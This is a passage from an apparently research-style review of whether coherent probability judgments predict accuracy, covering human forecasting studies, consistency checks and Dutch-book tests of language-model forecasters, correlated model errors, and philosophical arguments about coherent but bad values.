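The other four experiments had 2,858 participants and concerned an imaginary island with two species of turtle. Some participants learned how common each species was and how often each carried a certain gene. They then had to work out, for example, the probability that a turtle with the gene belonged to one of the species. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0% in these experiments. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size, so someone who had to choose a formula in advance should expect a smaller improvement. But earlier studies had found that weighting improved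 forecasts of sports results, economic data and US presidential elections.

Collins and colleagues think that weighting works for different reasons in the two kinds of task. In the turtle island problem, coherence is part of the task, because anyone who applies Bayes' theorem correctly to the given figures gets the right answer. In the general-knowledge quiz, coherence is a sign of knowledge. A student who is sure that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0% and 100%, which is coherent even if she has never thought about the laws of probability.

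If coherence is a sign of knowledge, it should be more informative when it is hard to achieve on purpose. The quiz experiments support this. One group of students saw the related statements together, and the other saw them far apart, separated by all the other topics. Weighting helped more when the statements were far apart. A student who sees them together can make her numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing, but a student who sees them far apart has to either know the answer or remember what she said some 60 questions ago.

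Even then, some people are coherent for bad reasons. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, so they were perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. With the formulas that favoured coherence most strongly, groups of 100 sometimes did slightly worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these people. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first on the Moon will be coherent too, so no formula based on coherence can distinguish her from an expert.

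The researchers also tried weighting people's answers to one question by their coherence on the others. In the quiz, this helped a little when the related statements were far apart and hardly at all when they were together. It worked better for the turtles, where the calculations all require much the same skill. So coherence about the moon landing is some evidence that a person knows about it, but little evidence that she has good judgment in general.

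### Studies that found no link

In the 1980s and 1990s, George Wright, Peter Ayton and their colleagues compared coherence with accuracy on several tasks, among people with different levels of expertise. They found no consistent correlation. Collins and colleagues object that these studies had too few participants to detect one reliably.

They also object that Wright and Ayton measured accuracy with squared errors, which add up regardless of direction, but measured coherence with average errors, which can cancel out. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 120% on one question and 80% on another would look perfectly coherent on average. Mellers and colleagues suggest that the results were also weak because the early studies seldom included groups with very different levels of skill.

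A later study with a larger sample also found no link between coherence and accuracy. *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) reports interviews with 133 men, 123 of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. The interviewer asked about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, and explained that when men in their 50s without symptoms take it for the first time, about 5% test positive and about 2.5% have cancer. The men then estimated how likely someone with a positive test is to have cancer, and how likely someone with cancer is to test positive.

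Those two estimates have to fit together. Out of 1,000 men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. If 17 men are in both groups, the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer is 17/50, or 34%, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive is 17/25, or 68%. If only 5 men are in both groups, the chances are 10% and 20%. The first is always half the second, so a man who knows nothing about the test can still be coherent if his estimates keep that ratio.

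The researchers measured accuracy with two other questions: the chance that an American man will ever be diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7%, according to published estimates) and the chance that he will die of it (2.8%). The correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.04). The 24 men who obeyed the rule exactly were, if anything, less accurate than the rest, and included the two least accurate men in the sample. A study of this size would almost always detect a correlation of a third, but it could easily miss one of 0.1.

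A man can know that one number should be half another without knowing how many men die of prostate cancer. The result therefore fits well with what Collins and colleagues found when they used coherence on one question to predict accuracy on another. Coherence and accuracy were related on the question that the rule did constrain. With 25 cases of cancer and 50 positive tests, the chance that a man with a positive test has cancer cannot be more than 50%, yet 36 men gave a higher figure. The 45 men who made this or another gross error put the chance, on average, at nearly twice the published figure of 34%, while the other 80 averaged slightly below the published figure. This is partly true by definition, since any answer above 50% is both incoherent and too high, but a coherence test is meant to catch answers that can't be right.

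In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022), Zhu, Newall and colleagues found that more coherent people were also more accurate. They explain both this result and the earlier failures with a model in which people estimate probabilities from a few mental samples, such as remembered cases.

Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by recalling five similar days, three of them wet, and says 60%. Later she estimates the chance of a dry day by recalling five others, three of them dry, and also says 60%. Her answers add up to 120%. If it rains on half of such days, each estimate will typically be off by about 22 percentage points when she recalls five days, and by about 7 when she recalls fifty. The sum of her two answers will typically miss 100% by about 32 points with five days and 10 with fifty. Recalling more days makes her both more accurate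 and more coherent.

If everyone in a study draws about the same number of samples, differences in their coherence are mostly luck and should predict little about their accuracy. That may be why studies of people with similar skills find no link between the two. Drawing more samples also doesn't correct for unrepresentative memories. Someone who mostly remembers wet days can recall hundreds of them and give probabilities of rain and no rain that add up to 100% but are still wrong.

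### Does incoherence cost people anything?

Economists traditionally argue that incoherent preferences are expensive. Suppose a shopper prefers strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and cherries to strawberries. She has some apples, and a trader offers to swap them for strawberries if she adds 10p. She agrees, then pays another 10p to swap the strawberries for cherries, and another 10p to swap the cherries for apples. She now has the apples she started with and 30p less. If the trader can repeat this until she runs out of money, she is called a "money pump".

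Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that this happens. None of the 107 articles they found on the subject showed a person repeatedly losing money in this way.

They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. Suppose someone prefers bet A to bet B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, leaving her with neither bet and $2 poorer. Of the 1,036 articles the search found, only four tested whether people lost money this way. In one, a third of people's choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of such trading and fell below 5% after nine. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds.

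Incoherence cost people money in these experiments, but most noticed and stopped. Outside the laboratory, nobody may be making such trades, and people may never find out that their preferences clash. Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one worth a closer look. They acknowledge that this lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, because so few people have looked for harm.

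The prostate study suggests one reason why harm from incoherence is hard to find. Whether the men had taken the PSA test depended more on advice from doctors and relatives than on their own beliefs about the risks, so incoherence in those beliefs could have had little effect on the decision.

### Changing one's mind

Coherence also applies to how beliefs change over time. Philip Tetlock, one of the psychologists behind the superforecaster research, had earlier tested this on experts in world politics, as he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Before an outcome was known, he asked experts how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely the outcome would be if that view was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right.

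These answers determine how confident the expert should be once the outcome is known. Suppose she is 80% confident in her view and gives the outcome a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rival is. Her odds of being right are 4 to 1, and the outcome is four times as likely on the rival view, so if it happens her confidence should fall to 50%. Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong usually lowered their confidence by much less than their own earlier answers required. Experts who saw everything through one big idea were worse at updating their beliefs than those who drew on many ideas, and they were also worse forecasters.

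In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied how 515 forecasters updated their forecasts on 481 questions from the same tournaments that produced the superforecasters. The forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked. On average, they made two forecasts per question, and each change was 20 percentage points. The best forecasters changed their minds often, but only a little each time. Forecasters who made frequent, small changes had an average Brier score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made rare, large ones. On this scale, someone who always says 50% scores 0.50.

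These habits seem to reflect different strengths. Forecasters who made small changes started with better forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who made frequent changes started no better than anyone else but improved more over time. When the researchers recalculated the scores with everyone's changes made 30% smaller, the scores got worse by up to 4%. So small changes are a sign of skill, but people can't become more accurate just by making their changes smaller.

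Large swings can be a sign of incoherence, because a coherent forecaster cannot expect to change her mind very much. If she starts at 50%, she should expect the squares of all her changes until the question is settled to add up to 0.25. A single jump from 50% to 0% or 100% gives exactly that. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, down to 20% and back up to 80% has already reached 0.81. This could be bad luck on one question, but if it keeps happening, she is probably overreacting to news.

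By a standard of this kind, forecasters in the tournament changed their minds too much on average, and only those who made small changes did so by about the right amount. Coherence over time was therefore associated with accuracy. But 65% of forecasters would have had better final scores if they had made larger changes, so overreaction can't have been their only problem.

### Can coherence get in the way of accuracy?

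Even if the most accurate people tend to be coherent, others may not become more accurate by trying to be coherent. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that people with limited time and attention often have to sacrifice accuracy for coherence or coherence for accuracy.

One of his examples is about buying a car. Car A costs $19,000 and has a four-star safety rating, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half stars, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. A buyer who always takes the cheapest car has coherent preferences, but she would give up three stars of safety to save a few dollars. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences of less than $1,000 and chooses the safer car. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the prices are close and the more expensive car is safer, but she prefers C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper. Although her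 preferences are circular, she will probably buy better cars than the first buyer.

Thorstad makes the same point about judging which of two cities is larger. Someone who keeps checking clues until one city is ahead by two will probably be right more often than someone who always goes by the single most reliable clue on which the cities differ, such as which one has an airport. But the first person's answers about three cities may sometimes go in a circle, like the guesses about Leeds, Bristol and Cardiff, which the second person's answers will never do. Using several methods can also lead to inconsistent choices. A shopper may think hard about which cereal to buy, stick with it for months out of habit, and then think again and switch, even though neither cereal has changed.

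This seems to conflict with the theorem that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent rival that is sure to score better. Thorstad replies that the theorem compares finished sets of beliefs, not the ways people arrive at them. People have to choose between ways of thinking, and one that guarantees coherence may do so by leaving out useful information.

Thorstad's case rests on examples, and he claims only that the trade-off between accuracy and coherence is common. His claim is compatible with the finding that superforecasters are better at both. A stronger runner may be faster than a weaker one over every distance, even though each has to slow down to run further. People who collect other people's judgments can also avoid some of the trade-off by letting each person think in whatever way works best and then correcting the incoherence by computer, as Collins and colleagues did.

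### When coherence predicts accuracy

Coherence is a good guide to people's accuracy when the right answer depends on the same reasoning that makes answers coherent, as in the turtle problems. It also works when people who don't know the facts would struggle to make their answers fit together, as when related questions are far apart. It probably works better in a group with a wide range of ability. It is a poor guide when people can be coherent by doing arithmetic or answering 50% to every question, or when the assessor tests them on one subject and relies on them for another.

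*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that measures how well people understand and apply the rules of probability. Such a test could be most useful for choosing among forecasters who have no track record yet. An earlier talk, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021), listed coherence among several predictors of a forecaster's accuracy, along with intelligence and a habit of making small updates. The best predictor was the forecaster's past accuracy.

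## Are language models that agree with themselves more accurate?

A psychologist who finds that someone is incoherent can often look up the right answers too. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) deals with cases where nobody can, for instance because a model is better at a task than any person who might mark its work. It proposes looking for answers that can't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although we can't tell which.

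The researchers started with chess, where programs play far better than people. In a position without pawns or castling, turning or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared how the program Leela Chess Zero rated them before and after the board was turned or reflected. The ratings run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They changed by more than 0.25 in only 0.6% of the positions, but a player's estimated chance of winning changed by up to 69%. Even a beginner who could never beat Leela could tell from such a large change that at least one of the two ratings was badly wrong.

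Language models did much worse when Fluri and colleagues asked them for forecasts. The probabilities a model gives for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was in 53%. On a harder check based on Bayes' theorem, GPT-4 failed seriously 59% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 69%. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but then granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. They think the model was fairly consistent on this task because each case contained only a few facts, so it could apply a simple rule.

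Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still be wrong. But if more coherent models are usually more accurate, a tester could at least use coherence to rank models on questions nobody can answer yet.

### Putting a price on incoherence

To find out, researchers need a measure of a model's incoherence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the profit a trader could make by betting against the model's forecasts. Suppose a model gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing. We treat these as the prices in two markets, one on the bill passing and one on it failing. The trader can change either price to whatever she likes. When the result comes in, each market pays her the natural logarithm, in dollars, of the new probability of what happened divided by the old one. If she moved the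 price the wrong way, the logarithm is negative and she has to pay.

She moves both prices to 50%. If the bill passes, she loses 18 cents in the market on passing, because she lowered the probability of what happened from 60% to 50%. But she gains 22 cents in the market on failing, because she raised the probability that the bill would not fail from 40% to 50%. If the bill fails, she loses 18 cents in the market on failing and gains 22 cents in the market on passing. Her guaranteed profit of 4 cents is the measure of incoherence. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as failing a check if the profit was at least 1 cent, which is about what the trader could make from forecasts of 50% and 60%.

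They tested forecasters built from eight language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. The researchers asked each question separately, applied ten checks, and compared each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score. Higher is worse on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The table also shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass each check.

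| What has to hold | Would always answering 50% pass? | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A guarantees B, then B is at least as likely as A | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
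| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| A is the weighted average of its chances with and without B | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "A and B" equals A times the chance of B if A happens | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same multiplication for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

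The multiplication checks predicted accuracy best. For example, if a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, it should give a 20% chance to the party winning and raising taxes. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was useful on the website questions but misleading on the news questions, where forecasters who did better on this check tended to be less accurate.

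Some of this will be luck, because there were at most 15 forecasters and the best of ten correlations will tend to look better than it really is. But the multiplication check for two events did well on both sets of questions. Better models also tend to be better at everything, which would produce a correlation even if coherence had no special connection with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also looked at errors on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, which correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten checks combined correlated at 0.62 and 0.49, so by this measure they were only slightly more informative than MMLU. With a different measure, based on how far the forecasts were from what random error could explain, the combined correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

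In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship among 15 more recent models. They showed each model 60 days of price changes for an unnamed stock and divided the possible changes for the next day into four ranges. Then they asked for the probability of every range and combination of ranges, with each of the 14 questions in a separate conversation. They used a computer to find the set of bets at the model's odds with the largest guaranteed profit. For example, one model gave 40% and 38% to two neighbouring ranges but 82% to the two together. A trader who bets on each range separately and against the pair will make about 1 cent for each dollar she stakes, whatever the stock does.

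The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy (1 would mean identical rankings). But large differences in coherence came with only small differences in accuracy. Incoherence varied a hundredfold, while the Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216.

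Some of these models were trained on data from after the dates in the test. A model that had memorized what a stock did would give coherent and accurate answers, which would strengthen the correlation without being evidence of good judgment. Brier scores near 0.2 suggest that the models had memorized little, if anything. But the same problem can affect any test that uses past events, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) warns that such leaks take many forms and make results hard to trust.

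### The forecaster who always says 50%

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks in the table. Her probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, she gives the same answer however we word the question, and she never makes "A and B" more likely than A. She fails checks that multiply probabilities, because half of 50% is 25% and she still says 50%. She also fails when the probabilities of two separate outcomes should add up to the probability of a third outcome, because 50% plus 50% is 100% and she again says 50%.

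On the news questions, the three checks she fails were the ones most closely correlated with accuracy. This isn't proof, and one of the three correlated poorly with accuracy on the website questions. But the news result is what we should expect if a check is more informative when a forecaster can't pass it without thinking about the question. Paleka and colleagues expect that it's hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world.

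Models' answers can lean toward 50%, though they don't usually answer 50% to everything. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold weather on a randomly chosen day in England. They found the same pattern of errors that psychologists had found in people. One explanation is that both people and models start from a vague assumption that anything could happen, and move away from it only as far as their evidence supports.

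Suppose a model's evidence supports a 40% chance of rain, a 20% chance of wind without rain, and a 60% chance of rain or wind. If each answer is shifted a fifth of the way toward 50%, the model's answers are 42%, 26% and 58%. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 68%. The most obvious test of coherence, checking that the chances of rain and no rain add up to 100%, would miss this error because the answers would be 42% and 58%. Zhu and Griffiths found that the larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

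A large enough set of consistency checks will catch someone who always says 50%. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that it won't catch someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### Unstable answers and inconsistent ones

The most recent models rarely fail the simple checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven of them, and their probabilities for a complete set of possibilities typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%, though the paper's main test was harder.

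Potash relies on the law of total probability, under which an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. In one question, three sources report on whether an invented textile plant will close. The model is given each source's past accuracy, and is told that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. In separate conversations, Potash asks how likely the plant is to close, how likely one of the sources, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is to be careful, and how likely the plant would be to close if the *Gazette* were careful or careless.

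The correct probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 25.8%. The correct probability that the plant closes is 11.4% if the *Gazette* is careful and 37.4% if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%, which is also the correct answer to the direct question of how likely the plant is to close. A model that gets all three parts right but answers 40% to the direct question is incoherent.

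Potash measures the gap in log-odds. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't. The gap between 40% and 30.7% is 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12. The least coherent, Claude Haiku 5.5, had an average gap of 0.37. Models that wrote longer chains of thought were no more coherent.

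Every question had a correct answer, so Potash could also check accuracy. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the gap was more than 0.5, the direct answer's error was on average between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1.

Part of this relation is mechanical, as Potash points out. A model's direct answer and the answer implied by its parts are two estimates of the same number, so a large gap between them means that at least one is far off, as with the doctors who assessed the same patient twice. We don't need a theory of judgment to explain why incoherent answers were less accurate, but a user can still use the relation to decide which answers to distrust.

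A small gap is less informative. Even when the gap was at most 0.1, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41, or very roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Some of this error comes from questions that described the sources only in words, so a model had to guess what number "usually" stood for. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average, at 0.26, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41.

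These two models also seem to be incoherent for different reasons. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". If a model's gaps are +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 across the three wordings, they average zero, so its answers are unstable but there is no sign that its judgments conflict. If the gaps are +0.4, +0.2 and +0.3, its judgments conflict under every wording. In this report's terms, the unstable model lacks robustness and the other lacks coherence.

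An average over three wordings still contains some chance variation, so Potash estimated that variation from the differences between wordings and subtracted it. This left 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's figure was small enough that the true value could be zero. Asking the same question in several ways and averaging the answers should therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence, but a good deal of Gemini's would remain. We also could not apply a fixed correction, because the conflicts went in different directions on different questions.

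Researchers can easily confuse the two problems if they run a test only once. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding irrelevant details to a prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times as incoherent. But instability doesn't fully explain the failures. When Fluri and colleagues repeated questions word for word, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the serious failures they had found by rewording the questions.

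### Making forecasts agree

If incoherence is a sign of error, removing it might make a model more accurate. Fluri and colleagues tried to remove it by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question first and then answer both together. Serious failures on the check for opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but failures rose from 13% to 17% on reworded questions and from 59% to 69% on the Bayes check. They consider the change on the Bayes check insignificant, and take the experiment as weak evidence that fixing one kind of incoherence doesn't fix the others.

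Paleka and colleagues corrected the forecasts by calculation instead. Their system asked GPT-4o mini a question and its opposite, found the coherent pair of forecasts that the trader in the example would choose, and returned the new answer to the original question. They repeated this on the corrected forecasts, for up to four rounds in all. Failures on the check for opposites fell from 43% to 9%. But the forecasts became less coherent on the multiplication checks, which had been the best guides to accuracy, and the Brier score got worse, from 0.185 to 0.201. Correcting the forecasts so that different wordings agreed improved the score to 0.175, and correcting them with the weighted-average check improved it to about 0.172. The researchers concluded that forcing forecasts to be coherent doesn't reliably make them more accurate.

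This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, which says that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set will always have a lower total penalty. The theorem is about the whole set, and the system returned only one answer from each set. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The correction changes these to 75% and 25%. If the event happens, the total penalty falls from 0.26 to 0.125, but the penalty for the original question rises from 0.01 to 0.0625, because the correction mixed a good answer with a bad one. If a model is worse at answering negated questions, this will happen often.

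### Do the forecasts describe a plausible world?

Forecasts can obey every law of probability and still be implausible together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and of it invading Austria at 7%. This is logically possible, but it implies that if Russia invades any of these countries, there is a 7-in-8 chance that it invades Austria.

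FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, looks for problems like this with a language model that reads an agent's forecasts on related questions, finds conflicting assumptions, and changes the numbers. In the Russia example, it might raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot. FutureSearch then measures the agent's inconsistency as the average size of these changes, in percentage points, across all the questions.

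The company tested nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions about events that had already happened. The agents researched the questions in a copy of the web frozen before the outcomes. The reviewer changed the forecasts of the most accurate agent, which used Claude Opus 5, by 0.96 points per question, and those of the least accurate, which used Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Of the 36 possible pairs of agents, 26 differed in consistency by more than chance could easily explain, compared with 22 for Brier scores.

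The reviewer's changes improved the Brier scores of all nine agents by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, although five of the improvements could be due to chance. The gains were small, though 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place on the company's leaderboard. The less consistent agents generally improved more.

Nobody can tell from the numbers alone that the forecasts about Russia are absurd. The same pair of numbers would look much less strange if the countries were Estonia and Russia's other neighbours instead of Austria. The reviewer has to know where Austria is and what Russia's government is likely to want. Because the reviewer uses this outside knowledge, the number of points it moves a forecast may partly measure how much the agent disagrees with the reviewer. FutureSearch's *World Modeling*, the documentation for this part of its product, describes the procedure as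 committing to one view of the causes behind related questions and applying it to all of them.

If the reviewer is a good forecaster, agents that disagree with it will tend to be less accurate, whether or not they are inconsistent. They will also gain more from having their forecasts moved towards its opinion. So neither the correlation nor the improvement shows that internal consistency is the cause. There is some evidence that the reviewer isn't simply making its own forecasts. According to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, the reviewer doesn't change its forecasts for most questions because they have no related questions to compare. A better test would be to show the reviewer each forecast by itself. If the size of its changes still predicted accuracy, the measure would reflect the reviewer's knowledge more than the agent's consistency.

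Nine agents is also a very small sample. Even if they were a random sample of independent agents, a correlation of 0.85 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. Several use the same underlying model with different software around it, so they aren't independent. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result because it sells forecasts that have gone through this review.

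FutureSearch acknowledges that an agent could be consistent and useless, and gives the example of one that answers 50% to everything. But even this agent would be inconsistent on some questions. If three people were competing for one job, its probabilities for them would add up to 150%. FutureSearch also argues that producing a coherent picture of the wrong world takes effort, since every forecast has to look reasonable while all of them are wrong in a coordinated way. This is true if the errors are independent. But an agent with a mistaken belief about Russia's intentions will make coordinated errors about Estonia, Poland and Moldova without any effort.

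### Predictable changes of mind

A coherent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way her own opinion will move. If she expects to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident now. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this principle to test whether models reason towards the truth or towards what they already thought. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.)

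He and colleagues had six models reason about forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported a given answer at each step. The researchers then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change that followed, and the Martingale Score is the slope of that relationship. A score of 0.1 means that the change per step is, on average, 6 points more upward for a model starting at 80% than for one starting at 20%. They call this tendency of strong beliefs to become stronger "entrenchment".

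The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 on forecasting, 0.09 on paper decisions and 0.10 on disputed opinions. Telling models to think critically only slightly reduced the average score across all the experiments. On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. At a score of 0.04, a model's forecasts were typically worse than answering 50% to every question.

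He and colleagues did not find a link between the score and accuracy for conference decisions on papers, perhaps because those decisions are a noisy guide to a paper's quality. They could not test for the link on disputed opinions, where entrenchment was strongest, because there was no right answer to compare with. A tester who uses the score to assess a model's judgment about values therefore has to assume that the link found in forecasting also holds for values.

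A positive score could also have a more innocent cause. A model might open with a cautious statement, such as that both sides have a point, and then reasonably become more confident as it works through evidence it already had. Its changes of mind would be predictable, but only because its opening understated its confidence. Although the test catches models that talk themselves into greater confidence, it misses those that ignore their own reasoning, because a model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of zero.

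### Making the same mistake again

All these tests compare a model's answers to different questions, or at different times. Many developers simply ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This doesn't help when the attempts repeat the same mistake, as witnesses who share a source can.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest of its answers scattered. The most common answer in 64 attempts will then be right less than 10% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that using the most common of 64 answers instead of a single answer makes small models less accurate on most problems in a hard science test. On these problems, the more often a small model agrees with itself, the more likely it is to be wrong.

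Chains of thought can make a model more likely to repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from models whose reasoning could be switched on or off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Agreement between attempts is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the model reasons first. The effect on voting was smaller than the increase in identical errors suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could make a difference.

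Asking other models is a limited check because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote doesn't show which one.

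Some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone, so two models can choose the same one without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often two models give the same wrong answer to how often other models choose that answer.

Language models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and reports correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the average squared error by about 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by about 53% if the correlation is 0.2. The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, because forecasters predicting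 the same outcomes share some error even if their judgment is perfect. For example, two people who correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict, especially if they come from the same developer. More accurate models were also more likely to share their mistakes. Replacing weak models with strong ones will therefore reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors will be harder to catch by comparing the models' answers.

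## Can a coherent agent have bad values, and can good judgment be incoherent?

Coherent forecasts can all be wrong, but events will eventually reveal the errors, whereas no event will ever reveal that someone's values are wrong. If a person's values could be terrible and still perfectly coherent, a test of coherence would never detect the problem, and nothing else would later correct the result.

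### A perfectly coherent tyrant

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. He thought that reason deals only with truth and falsehood, and he wasn't recommending either preference. In his view, a desire can't be false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. He allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or if it leads us to choose means that won't work. But someone who knows exactly what will happen to the world and to his finger can prefer the world's destruction without making either mistake.

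The American philosopher Allan Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, gave the idea a more vivid form with an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows how much it hurts them, he chooses effective methods, and he has no gentler values that pull the other way. The argument from his case goes like this:

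1. A test of coherence compares an agent's attitudes only with one another.
2. Caligula's attitudes could fit one another perfectly.
3. So Caligula could pass every test of coherence, however long.
4. Someone who thinks that he has most reason to torture people for fun has bad judgment.
5. So an agent can pass every test of coherence and still have bad judgment.

Gibbard was responding to Christine Korsgaard, who would deny that Caligula's attitudes could really fit together. As a constructivist, Korsgaard thinks that facts about what we have reason to do depend on the point of view of people who make judgments about reasons. Kenneth Walden distinguishes two kinds of constructivist. Kantians such as Korsgaard think that anyone who reasons about what to do is thereby committed to some moral principles, while Humeans think that reasoning commits people to little, if anything.

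Korsgaard argues, roughly, that to act on a desire people have to treat it as a reason, and that they do this because of how they see themselves, perhaps as parents or doctors. They need some such view of themselves because they are human beings, who can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. So whenever they value anything, they implicitly value their own humanity, and consistency then requires them to value everyone else's.

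If Korsgaard's argument works, Caligula is incoherent after all. Its last step looks weakest, because Caligula can value his own power to reflect and choose because it is his, just as a man can value his own comfort without caring about anybody else's, and neither involves an obvious contradiction. Even if Korsgaard is right, a tester could not find the flaw just by comparing Caligula's answers, but would also have to accept her argument, which many philosophers don't.

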